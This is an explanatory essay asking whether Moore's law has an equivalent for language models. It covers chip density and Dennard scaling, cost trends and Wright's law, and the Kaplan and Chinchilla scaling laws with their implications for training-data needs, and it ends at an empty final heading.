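# Does Moore's Law Apply to Language Model Capability and Training Data?

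## What do Moore's law and AI scaling laws each say?

Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, first given as one year and later as about two. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computing power. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to part of that improvement. People often compare scaling laws with Moore's law and speak of "a Moore's law for AI", but the phrase covers several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

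### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Moore ran research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor. Integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon, were only a few years old. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) began by explaining how the cost per component depends on the number of components on a chip. At first, the cost per component falls almost in inverse proportion to their number, because more components share the price of the silicon and the package. But a chip with more components is also more likely to contain a defect. Past some point, so many chips fail that the cost per component rises again, so at any given date there is a number of components per chip at which each component costs least.

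Moore tracked the number of components per chip at which each component cost least to make. His *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995) defines a component as a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor. The number was about ten in 1962 and about 50 in 1965, and he expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for that rate to change much for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components by 1975. Sixteen yearly doublings from a single transistor in 1959 give about that figure.

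Moore had little evidence for his forecast. He had drawn his line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, a Computer History Museum web page on the origin of the law. The forecast still came close. *Better, Cheaper Chips*, in the Los Angeles Times, counts nine doublings in the ten years.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by cause to see whether it could last. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or about 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in circuit and device design, mostly ways of wasting less of the surface on wiring and on insulation between components. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but the densest memory chips had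 so little idle surface left that he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Once that contribution ran out, he suggested, complexity might double every two years by the end of the decade.

The measured quantity also changed slightly. Moore's 1975 chart plots the component counts of complex chips, without the 1965 condition that the count be the one with the lowest cost per component. The popular version of the law usually drops this condition too, which matters for any comparison with AI that depends on price. Both papers treat the component count as a function of the date, which can be written as $n(t) = n_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$, where $t$ is the date and $T$ is the doubling time, one year in the first paper and two in the second.

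### How a language model learns from text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words produced by a program called a tokenizer. A token is about 0.8 of an English word, though the ratio depends on the tokenizer and the text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

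The model is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, training begins with the parameters at random values, and the first and longest stage is pre-training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that does come next would have received a higher probability. It repeats this across a very large collection of web pages, books, computer code and other documents. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. Meta pre-trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning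 Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026).

Loss is the score that training tries to lower. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and take the negative logarithm; the loss is the average over many tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid \text{the tokens before } x_i)$$

A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gives it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. Raising $e$ to the power of the loss gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same loss, which is about 7 for a loss of 2 and about 20 for a loss of 3. Researchers measure loss on text they held back from training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising.

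Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in FLOP (floating point operations). It is a count, not a speed. Each token costs roughly six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments, so for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens the compute is

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The smallest of the first Llama 3 models has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many. But training it took more than twice the compute, about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, because its developers trained it on fifty times as much text. A model can therefore be "bigger" in parameters, training text or compute without being bigger in all three.

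A pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives, so it is not much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers show the model examples of instructions with good answers, adjust it towards the answers people prefer, and, in fields such as mathematics and programming, reward it when an automatic checker accepts its solution. Post-training can greatly change what a model can do for its users, but the best-established scaling laws describe only pre-training.

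### One law has a date in it and the other does not

Kaplan and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, as long as the other inputs were not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by only about 5 per cent, and using ten times the compute efficiently lowered it by about 11 per cent.

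The main difference from Moore's law is that the scaling-law formulas include parameters, tokens and operations, but not the date. If chipmakers had stopped improving their factories in 1966, Moore's forecast would have been wrong within a year or two. If AI developers stopped building larger models tomorrow, the loss would stop falling too, but the scaling law would be just as accurate as before, because it describes how the loss would change if those inputs grew. Forecasting the loss at a future date also requires an estimate of how fast they will grow.

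Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, makes that addition explicit. Suppose that developers spend the same amount of energy every year, while better chips and software double the compute they get from each unit of energy $\beta$ times a year. Adding up the compute over $t$ years gives

$$C(t) = C_0\left(1 + \frac{2^{\beta t}-1}{\beta \ln 2}\right).$$

Under the fitted scaling law, some of the loss is irreducible, meaning that no amount of scale removes it. The rest, called the excess loss, shrinks to a fraction $(C(t)/C_0)^{-\kappa}$ of its starting value, where $\kappa$ is an exponent estimated from training experiments. Calendar time enters only through $\beta$.

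Lu's illustration sets $\kappa$ at 0.063. If efficiency doubles every two years, the pace of Moore's 1975 forecast, ten years yield about 90 times the starting compute and remove about a quarter of the excess loss. With no gains in efficiency, they yield 11 times the compute and remove about 14 per cent. These results depend heavily on $\kappa$. A well-known 2022 fit, reproduced by van Duijn and colleagues, implies a value of about 0.15, which would halve the excess loss over the same ten years with efficiency doubling. The set-up is also artificial, because it holds the energy budget fixed and pools ten years of compute as if one model could use it all. It has little value as a forecast, but it shows how an assumption about efficiency over time turns a formula with no dates into one with dates, and how much that assumption affects the result.

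Neither law follows from physics. In late 2024, when people in the industry were arguing over whether scaling had stalled, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called scaling laws empirical observations, like Moore's law, and welcomed some scepticism about them (Fortune, 2025). Lu goes further and treats Moore's law as a coordination device, an expectation around which an industry organised its work. That could also be true of AI scaling laws, but it would explain why people keep buying compute, not why the loss changes with compute as it does.

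### Four claims under one name

Someone who says that AI has a Moore's law may mean any of these:

1. *The inputs grow exponentially.* The magazine Asterisk, citing the research institute Epoch AI, put the growth in compute for leading machine-learning models at about 100 million-fold between 2012 and 2023. That works out at a doubling every five months or so. It is a trend over time, as Moore's was, but a trend in what goes in. It could continue while models hardly improved.
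2. *Error falls predictably as the inputs grow.* This is the scaling law proper, and it has no schedule.
3. *Capability doubles on a schedule.* The claim needs a unit. Components can be counted, and twice as many is a plain statement, but nobody has an agreed meaning for "twice as capable". One candidate is the length of task that a model can complete.
4. *A fixed capability gets cheaper on a schedule.* Here the performance stays put and the price moves. This is the nearest relative of Moore's 1965 paper, which was about the cost of a component from the start.

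People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another. If inputs grow exponentially, a scaling law can be used to predict how error will fall over time, as in Lu's calculation. Predicting capability would also require a rule for turning lower loss into new abilities, which the scaling law doesn't contain. According to Asterisk's article, it is hard to say what an 11 per cent lower loss means for how powerful a model is. Costs can also fall without progress at the frontier, because engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run the best model for years without anyone building a better one.

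Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known version of the comparison in a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*. His first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This goes further than the published scaling laws, which concern loss rather than "intelligence". He mentions Moore's law only in his second observation, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. He considers this far stronger than Moore's law, which he gives as "2x every 18 months". Altman's comparison is therefore about price at fixed capability, and is not a claim that models double in ability.

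The eighteen-month figure matches Moore's 1965 forecast that cost would fall to a tenth in five years, which is a halving every eighteen months. Neither of his papers gives eighteen months as a doubling time. If the figure refers to cost, Altman is comparing two rates of cost decline, a tenfold fall in one year and a tenfold fall in five.

As evidence for this rate, he cites the price per token of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, and puts the drop at about 150-fold. A tenfold drop each year would have given about twentyfold over that period. A company can also cut prices for commercial reasons, and because the models differ, the comparison supports his claim only if GPT-4o is at least as good as GPT-4. Two products from one seller can't establish a yearly rate for the whole field.

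### Whether text can keep up

All four claims leave open whether developers can get enough text. Developers can buy more compute and use it to train models with more parameters, but people write most text for their own reasons, and a larger training budget doesn't make them write faster.

Researchers have revised their estimates of how much extra text a larger model needs. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a hundredfold increase in compute calls for only about three and a half times as many tokens. The 2022 work that van Duijn and colleagues describe found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, so the same increase in compute calls for about ten times as many tokens. If compute keeps doubling every few months, training at that ratio will soon need more text than people have written.

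Moore did not have this worry about silicon. He expected the industry to keep using it partly because it was an "abundant and relatively inexpensive starting material". His forecast concerned how much manufacturers could fit onto a piece of silicon, whereas a language model's training data has to grow along with the model.

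## Why did Moore's law hold for decades, and what ended it?

Transistors give off heat. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (Shape of Code, 2026) points out that a chip would eventually melt if a manufacturer kept adding transistors and nothing else changed. Manufacturers avoided this for decades because smaller transistors also used less power, a relationship called Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM. It broke down in the mid-2000s, and much of what people mean by "the end of Moore's law" dates from then, although the number of transistors per chip kept rising.

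### Why smaller transistors were better transistors

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on the gate lets current flow through a channel of silicon underneath. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens if an engineer divides every dimension, including the insulator's thickness, and every voltage by the same factor $k$. The concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts must also rise by a factor of $k$. Voltage and distance shrink together, so the electric field inside the transistor stays the same and the electrons move at the same speed. The current falls by a factor of $k$ because the channel is $k$ times narrower.

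The other quantities follow by arithmetic. Capacitance, in the table below, is the charge the gate needs per volt, and it helps determine how long the switch takes to turn on.

| Quantity | Formula | After shrinking by $k$ | With $k = 1.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, $A$ | length × width | $1/k^2$ | 0.51 |
| Capacitance, $C$ | proportional to $A$ / insulator thickness | $1/k$ | 0.71 |
| Delay | $VC/I$ | $1/k$ | 0.71 |
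| Power per transistor | $VI$ | $1/k^2$ | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | $VI/A$ | $1$ | 1 |

With $k = 1.4$, a chip of the same size holds about twice as many transistors, each switches about 40 per cent faster, and the chip gives off no more heat than before.

Dennard's team tested the rule on real transistors with $k = 5$, shrinking the channel from about 5 micrometres to 1 and the insulator from 100 nanometres to 20. After they rescaled voltage and current by a factor of five, the measurements from the large and small transistors nearly matched. They attributed the exact match in current to luck, since they could not measure the channel length precisely.

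Chipmakers followed the rule only loosely, according to a 2005 review by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, they kept the supply voltage at 5 volts through four generations of chips. They could do this because they had switched to CMOS circuits, which used about a tenth of the power. Voltage fell in step with size only after that. Designers also doubled the clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes per second) with each generation, while faster transistors alone would have raised it 1.4-fold. Heat per unit of area rose about thirtyfold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s. So even in its best years, the trend depended partly on letting chips run hotter, which was possible because early chips ran cool.

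### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor in its "off" state still leaks a little current. The leak depends exponentially on the threshold voltage $V_{th}$, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on:

$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_{th}/S}$$

Here $S$ is the change in threshold voltage that changes the leak tenfold, about 0.08 volts based on figures in Horowitz and colleagues' review. Dennard's rule requires the threshold to fall along with every other voltage, but $S$ depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.29 volts, one step of $k = 1.4$, therefore makes the leak about 25 times larger.

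Dennard and colleagues noticed this flaw in 1974. Cooling the chip in proportion could in principle restore the scaling, but one step of 1.4 would mean going from room temperature to about −60 °C. The cold would also have upset the scaling of the current, so Dennard and colleagues accepted the flaw. It mattered mostly for memory chips at the time, but thirty years later it mattered for every fast processor. Horowitz and colleagues cite a calculation that a chip uses the least power overall when leakage takes about 30 per cent as much energy as useful switching. Past that point, lowering the threshold voltage wastes more energy than it saves. The gate insulator had meanwhile thinned to a practical limit of several atoms thick, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014).

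With the threshold voltage stuck, lowering the supply voltage makes a transistor slower, so from the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s the supply voltage fell slowly or not at all. The energy of one switching event is proportional to $CV^2$. Under Dennard's rule, that energy fell by a factor of $k^3$, or about 2.7, per generation, which exactly offset the heat from twice as many transistors switching 1.4 times as often. With a fixed voltage, only the capacitance shrinks, so the energy falls by a factor of just 1.4, and the same improvement in density and speed doubles the heat. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) reports that voltage actually fell by about 15 per cent per generation where the rule needed 30, so heat per unit of area still rose by nearly half each generation.

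Silicon has to stay below roughly 100 °C to work reliably, so designers stopped raising clock speeds. One chipmaker abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to Asterisk.

### More cores and specialised circuits

A slower circuit can run at a lower voltage, so two processing units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed using less energy. Manufacturers therefore began to put several simpler processors, called cores, on one chip. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) traces this change to the rapid growth of heat per unit of area in the early 2000s. But extra cores help only if the programmer can divide the work among them, which earlier gains in clock speed had never required.

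Power limited the number of cores too. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) gives an example in which two generations of shrinking fit four times as many cores on a chip, but only half of them can run at once. Engineers call the idle part of the chip "dark silicon". The example agrees with the arithmetic above, since two steps at a fixed voltage halve the energy per switch, and running four times the cores at the same speed would therefore need twice the power. According to *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019), adding cores did not sustain the old doubling of processor performance every 18 to 24 months.

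If part of a chip has to sit idle anyway, designers can fill it with circuits that each do one job very efficiently and switch on only when needed. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) describes these specialised circuits as a perfect fit for the power limit. Processors that train language models take this idea furthest, with hardware built around the few operations that AI uses most. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) calls specialised hardware the only known way to keep raising computation per dollar and per watt, and cites a claim by the chip designer Nvidia that its optimisations have cut the energy for a computation a thousandfold. Even so, one rack of 72 Nvidia processors gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat, while the average American household uses about one kilowatt of power.

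Once a circuit closely fits its task, specialising it further gains little. In 1975 Moore expected a similar limit to "cleverness" in design, because there was only so much wasted space to remove.

### Where density and cost stand now

Until 2004, speed, energy use, density and cost all improved together, so nobody needed to say which of them "Moore's law" meant. *Thermodynamic Computing* criticizes the popular press for using the name for all four.

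Density is the part of Moore's law that has lasted longest. For more than a decade manufacturers have struggled to pack circuits more tightly on a flat surface, so they have also built transistors upwards. They have kept naming each generation after a shrinking length that, as Stanford Emerging Technology Review explains, no longer corresponds to anything physical. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites the analysis firm TechInsights' estimate of about 313 million transistors per square millimetre in dense logic at the 2-nanometre generation. That gives each transistor a square about 57 nanometres on a side.

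It is less clear how fast density is still growing. In 2023, Asterisk described the growth as exponential for buyers who could pay any price. But Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) wrote after the industry's main device conference in December 2025 that improvement in scaling, power and chip cost had "slowed to a crawl" despite massive research (*Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*).

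Cost per transistor falls only while the number of transistors per square millimetre of silicon grows faster than the cost of processing that area. It stopped falling around 2011 or 2012. Asterisk dates the change to 2011 and the 28-nanometre generation. The Stanford review dates it to about 2012, using a chart from an industry presentation that ends around 2016. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, quotes Milind Shah of Google telling a 2023 conference course that the cost had stalled at 28 nanometres and stayed flat from one generation to the next. Or-Bach has an interest in this claim because he predicted the stall in 2014 and built a business on an alternative, but the other two accounts give nearly the same date.

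The newest estimate is that transistors are getting more expensive to make. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) models a large AI chip made by TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. In this model, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to make in TSMC's N5 generation and about $11 in A16, three generations later. One reason is that big chips are more likely to contain a defect, the same effect that set the optimum in Moore's 1965 paper. Bajarin, a consultant, derived these figures from assumptions about prices, yields and density, and he is much more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the dollar amounts.

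Whether Moore's law has ended depends on which of Moore's papers defines it. The 1965 version, which included a condition of lowest cost, failed more than ten years ago. The 1975 version dropped that condition and still holds, though it is apparently slowing.

### What kept the doubling going

Dennard scaling explains why it was worth making transistors smaller. It doesn't explain why manufacturers managed to do so on schedule.

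Moore's law held partly because the chip industry planned for it to hold. In *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, Bohr (2007), writing from inside Intel, recalls that Dennard's principles "became a roadmap for the semiconductor industry". The industry later drew up formal roadmaps; the current one is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials, design software and factories, usually from different companies, and each has to commit money years before the others are ready. A shared date makes that less risky. The current roadmap's chair, Paolo Gargini, predicted that the optical printing of circuits would reach its limit around 2029, according to Asterisk.

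This explanation is hard to test, since nobody can observe a chip industry with the same physics but no roadmap. It is also limited, because expectations of faster clocks were as strong as expectations of denser chips, yet they did not stop transistors from leaking current.

Growing chip sales paid for the steady improvements that Moore's law describes. For decades customers could assume that computing would get cheaper, so they wrote more demanding software, which created demand for the next chips. Factories have also become more expensive. Bajarin estimates that a factory able to process 50,000 silicon wafers a month cost roughly $16 billion for the N5 generation of chips and $28 to 30 billion for the newest generations. He argues that AI is the first market able to pay such costs without getting cheaper transistors in return, and that chipmakers might have had to slow down drastically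 without it.

Research effort had to grow too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014 and dividing it by the wage of skilled workers. The growth in transistors per chip stayed at about 35 per cent a year, so each researcher's contribution halved about every ten years. Other ways of deciding which spending counts put the industry-wide rise in researchers between 8-fold and 26-fold.

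Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary, objects that none of this should surprise anyone. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as the first one, and the next doubling has to add another 32 million times the original density. The commentary sees no reason to expect that to take the same number of people as the first doubling. This is a fair criticism of treating exponential growth as normal, and of the word "harder" in the title. But the commentary accepts the finding that matters for forecasting, that density grew at a steady exponential rate only because the effort behind it kept increasing.

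### Wright's law

There is another way to describe falling costs, and it leaves out the calendar. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from the example of aeroplanes, that the cost of a product falls as a power of the total number ever made. If $x$ is cumulative production and $a$ and $w$ are constants,

$$C = a\,x^{-w}.$$

Under Wright's law with $w = 0.32$, for instance, every doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by 20 per cent. This is usually interpreted as people learning by making things. Moore's law, extended to the cost of any technology, becomes $C = b\,e^{-mt}$, where $t$ is time and $b$ and $m$ are constants. If production stopped, the cost would stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling under Moore's.

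In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors and memory chips to beer and aluminium, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. For every possible pair of years, they fitted each formula to the data up to the earlier year, predicted the cost in the later year and compared the prediction with the actual cost. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind and slightly worse over long periods. Forecast accuracy depended far more on the technology than on the formula.

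Such a close result looks odd for two laws with such different meanings, but there is a simple reason for it, which an earlier researcher, Sahal, had worked out. Suppose cumulative production itself grows exponentially, as $x = c\,e^{gt}$. Solving for $t$ and substituting into Moore's formula gives

$$C = b\left(\frac{x}{c}\right)^{-m/g},$$

which is Wright's law with $w = m/g$. Cumulative production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every one of the 62 cases, and the measured values of $w$ were close to $m/g$. The data therefore can't show whether time or production drives the cost down. Nagy and colleagues note that their database had few cases in which output fell sharply, and those would be the informative ones. Wright's law also needs a forecast of production before it can give a cost for a future year.

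Like Wright's law and unlike Moore's, AI scaling laws do not include time as a variable. A steady trend over time is weak evidence that the trend would continue if the inputs grew more slowly.

### What a comparison with AI has to show

A Moore's law for AI would need a mechanism that explains the trend. Chip designers could use Dennard's rules to calculate how the next generation of chips would perform, and the paper that set out those rules also identified the property that would eventually make them fail. Researchers can't tell from a curve fitted to past models what would end the trend unless someone can explain the curve's shape.

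A Moore's law for language models would also need a unit that means the same thing at both ends of the trend. A transistor count is such a unit, unlike the "nanometres" in the names of chip generations, which stopped having a consistent meaning years ago. The cost per unit should also fall, because otherwise progress comes from buying more units, as chipmakers' customers have largely done since about 2012.

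Finally, the inputs must be able to grow for as long as the trend is supposed to last. The research effort behind Moore's law doubled about once a decade. Training compute for leading AI models doubled about every five months between 2012 and 2023, and another ten years at that pace would multiply it by about 17 million. If developers increased parameters and training text in equal proportion, they would need about 4,000 times as much text.

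## How much better does a model get with more compute and data?

OpenAI published one of the two best-known scaling laws in 2020, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the other in 2022. The two teams disagreed about how to divide compute between a larger model and more text, and that division largely determines how much text AI developers need.

### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each input, using runs in which the other inputs were plentiful. For $N$ parameters, $D$ tokens or $C$ compute, the loss is

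$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ are constants that depend on the tokenizer. The fits held across six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute. The model's shape mattered far less than its size. Changing the ratio of width to depth fortyfold moved the loss by only a few per cent.

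With exponents this small, large reductions in loss are very expensive. To halve the loss, a developer needs $(C_2/C_1)^{0.050} = 2$, so

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = 2^{1/0.050} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}050{,}000.$$

Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, about 9,100 times the parameters, or about 1,500 times the data. The result is very sensitive to the exponent. With the 0.057 the team measured before correcting for batch size (the amount of text a model reads between adjustments), halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute.

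Kaplan's team also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. The best model size grew as $C^{0.73}$ and the data as $C^{0.27}$, so ten times the compute should go to a model about five times as large, trained on about twice as much text. Model size grows faster because larger models learn more from each token. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this looks contradictory, because the loss has a larger exponent for data than for parameters, so extra text should lower it faster. For a fixed amount of compute, the lowest loss came from a very large model whose training ended well before it had stopped improving.

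Kaplan's team recognised that the formulas could not hold forever. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero. The formulas also contradict each other at large scale, where the loss calculated from compute drops below what is possible with a dataset that grows so slowly. The team estimated that this happens at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and $10^{24}$ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They conjectured that a model of that size might have extracted all the reliable information in text. The conjecture depended on data growing slowly, and DeepMind overturned that part of their work.

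### Chinchilla and its three-part formula

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Other developers had been following the 2020 advice. Four of the largest models at the time had 175 to 530 billion parameters, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

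In one set of experiments, the DeepMind team fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. At each budget, loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because small models lacked capacity and large ones used up the budget before they had trained on enough text. The size with the lowest loss grew roughly as the square root of compute. Tracking the lowest loss across many training runs gave nearly the same result.

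They also fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because it can't know for certain which word comes next. The size term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, however long the model is trained. The data term, $B/D^{\beta}$, is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. The formula assumes that the model is trained on each text only once; training on repeated text requires a different formula.

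Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this fit. They did not have the original results, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their constants differ noticeably from the originals:

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
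| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original paper's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, which was one clue that something had gone wrong. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors when it should have added them, so it stopped before finding the best constants. The published paper also rounded $\beta$ to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

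Researchers have offered several explanations for why Kaplan's team reached different advice. Hoffmann and colleagues blame the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Training works best when this rate shrinks steadily and reaches its minimum as the text runs out. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all runs, so models trained on less text still had a high learning rate and performed worse than they should have. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead traces the difference to the team's use of small models and its choice to leave out embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers. Their share of the total is large in small models and becomes tiny as models grow. These explanations can all be partly right, and under each of them the 2020 advice resulted from how the team ran its experiments and counted parameters.

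DeepMind tested its own advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Under the corrected fit, Gopher has a size term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.13. Chinchilla's are both about 0.08, so its total loss is about 0.03 lower.

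### Where twenty tokens per parameter comes from

Suppose a developer makes a model 1 per cent larger and cuts its text by 1 per cent, which leaves the compute, $6ND$, practically unchanged. The size term falls by about $\alpha$ per cent and the data term rises by about $\beta$ per cent. At the best division of compute, these two changes cancel out:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

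Combining this with $C = 6ND$ gives

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, both exponents would be one half. The corrected constants give 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for data, and the difference is within the margin of error. So the best amount of data grows roughly as the square root of compute.

For Gopher's budget of $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the corrected constants give about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The usual rule rounds this to 20. With $D = 20N$, the compute is $120N^2$, so

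$$N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{120}} \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{10\,C}{3}}.$$

By this rule, a trillion-parameter model should train on 20 trillion tokens. The correction matters a lot here because Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give about 60 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget, and the ratio rises with compute. For a trillion-parameter model, their paper gives 21 trillion tokens by one method and 94 trillion by the formula.

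The rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute and does not count the computation needed to run the model. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a small model on more text than the rule recommends. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. According to the corrected fit, an 81-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute would have a loss about 0.05 lower, but each answer would take roughly ten times as much computation. The comparison is rough, because Meta used different text and none of Hoffmann's runs went beyond about 340 tokens per parameter. Still, it shows why demand for text can grow faster than the square-root rule implies.

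### How much could more text still help?

If developers can keep adding parameters but run short of text, the size term can shrink towards zero while the data term can't. The formula gives the size of that remaining penalty. For 15 trillion tokens, about what Llama 3 read, the corrected fit gives

$$\frac{2085.43}{(15 \times 10^{12})^{0.3658}} \approx 0.032.$$

The table compares this with a much more generous limit of 400 trillion tokens, and with the original constants.

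| Limit on text | Data term, Hoffmann and colleagues | Data term, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| 400 trillion tokens | 0.028 | 0.010 |

Both fits predict only a small further reduction in loss. Training on 27 times as much text would lower a loss of nearly 2 by 0.044 under the original constants and by 0.022 under the corrected ones. But these predictions extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Hoffmann's longest runs used about 500 billion tokens, so even the 15-trillion figure is a thirtyfold extrapolation. The two estimates of the irreducible loss also differ by 0.12, which is more than any value in the table.

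The data aren't enough to determine which constants are right, because very different curves fit the same runs about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs, including Besiroglu's reconstruction. For each set, they applied the standard fitting method and then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Better fitting would narrow some of these ranges, but in an artificial example, two curves whose fitting errors were within 1 per cent of the minimum still differed 75-fold.

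The choice of training runs can make this worse. If every model in an experiment reads 20 tokens per parameter, the size and data terms fall together, and the fit can't show how much each contributes. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 1,900 small models. When experiments varied size and data independently, their fits predicted new results better in 97 per cent of comparisons. Of 24 published experiments the paper checked, 13 had too little variation to separate the terms well. Hoffmann's had enough, since its ratios ran from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. Its data term is therefore better supported than most, but that does not make it safe to extend the curve to 400 trillion tokens.

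### The scaling paradox

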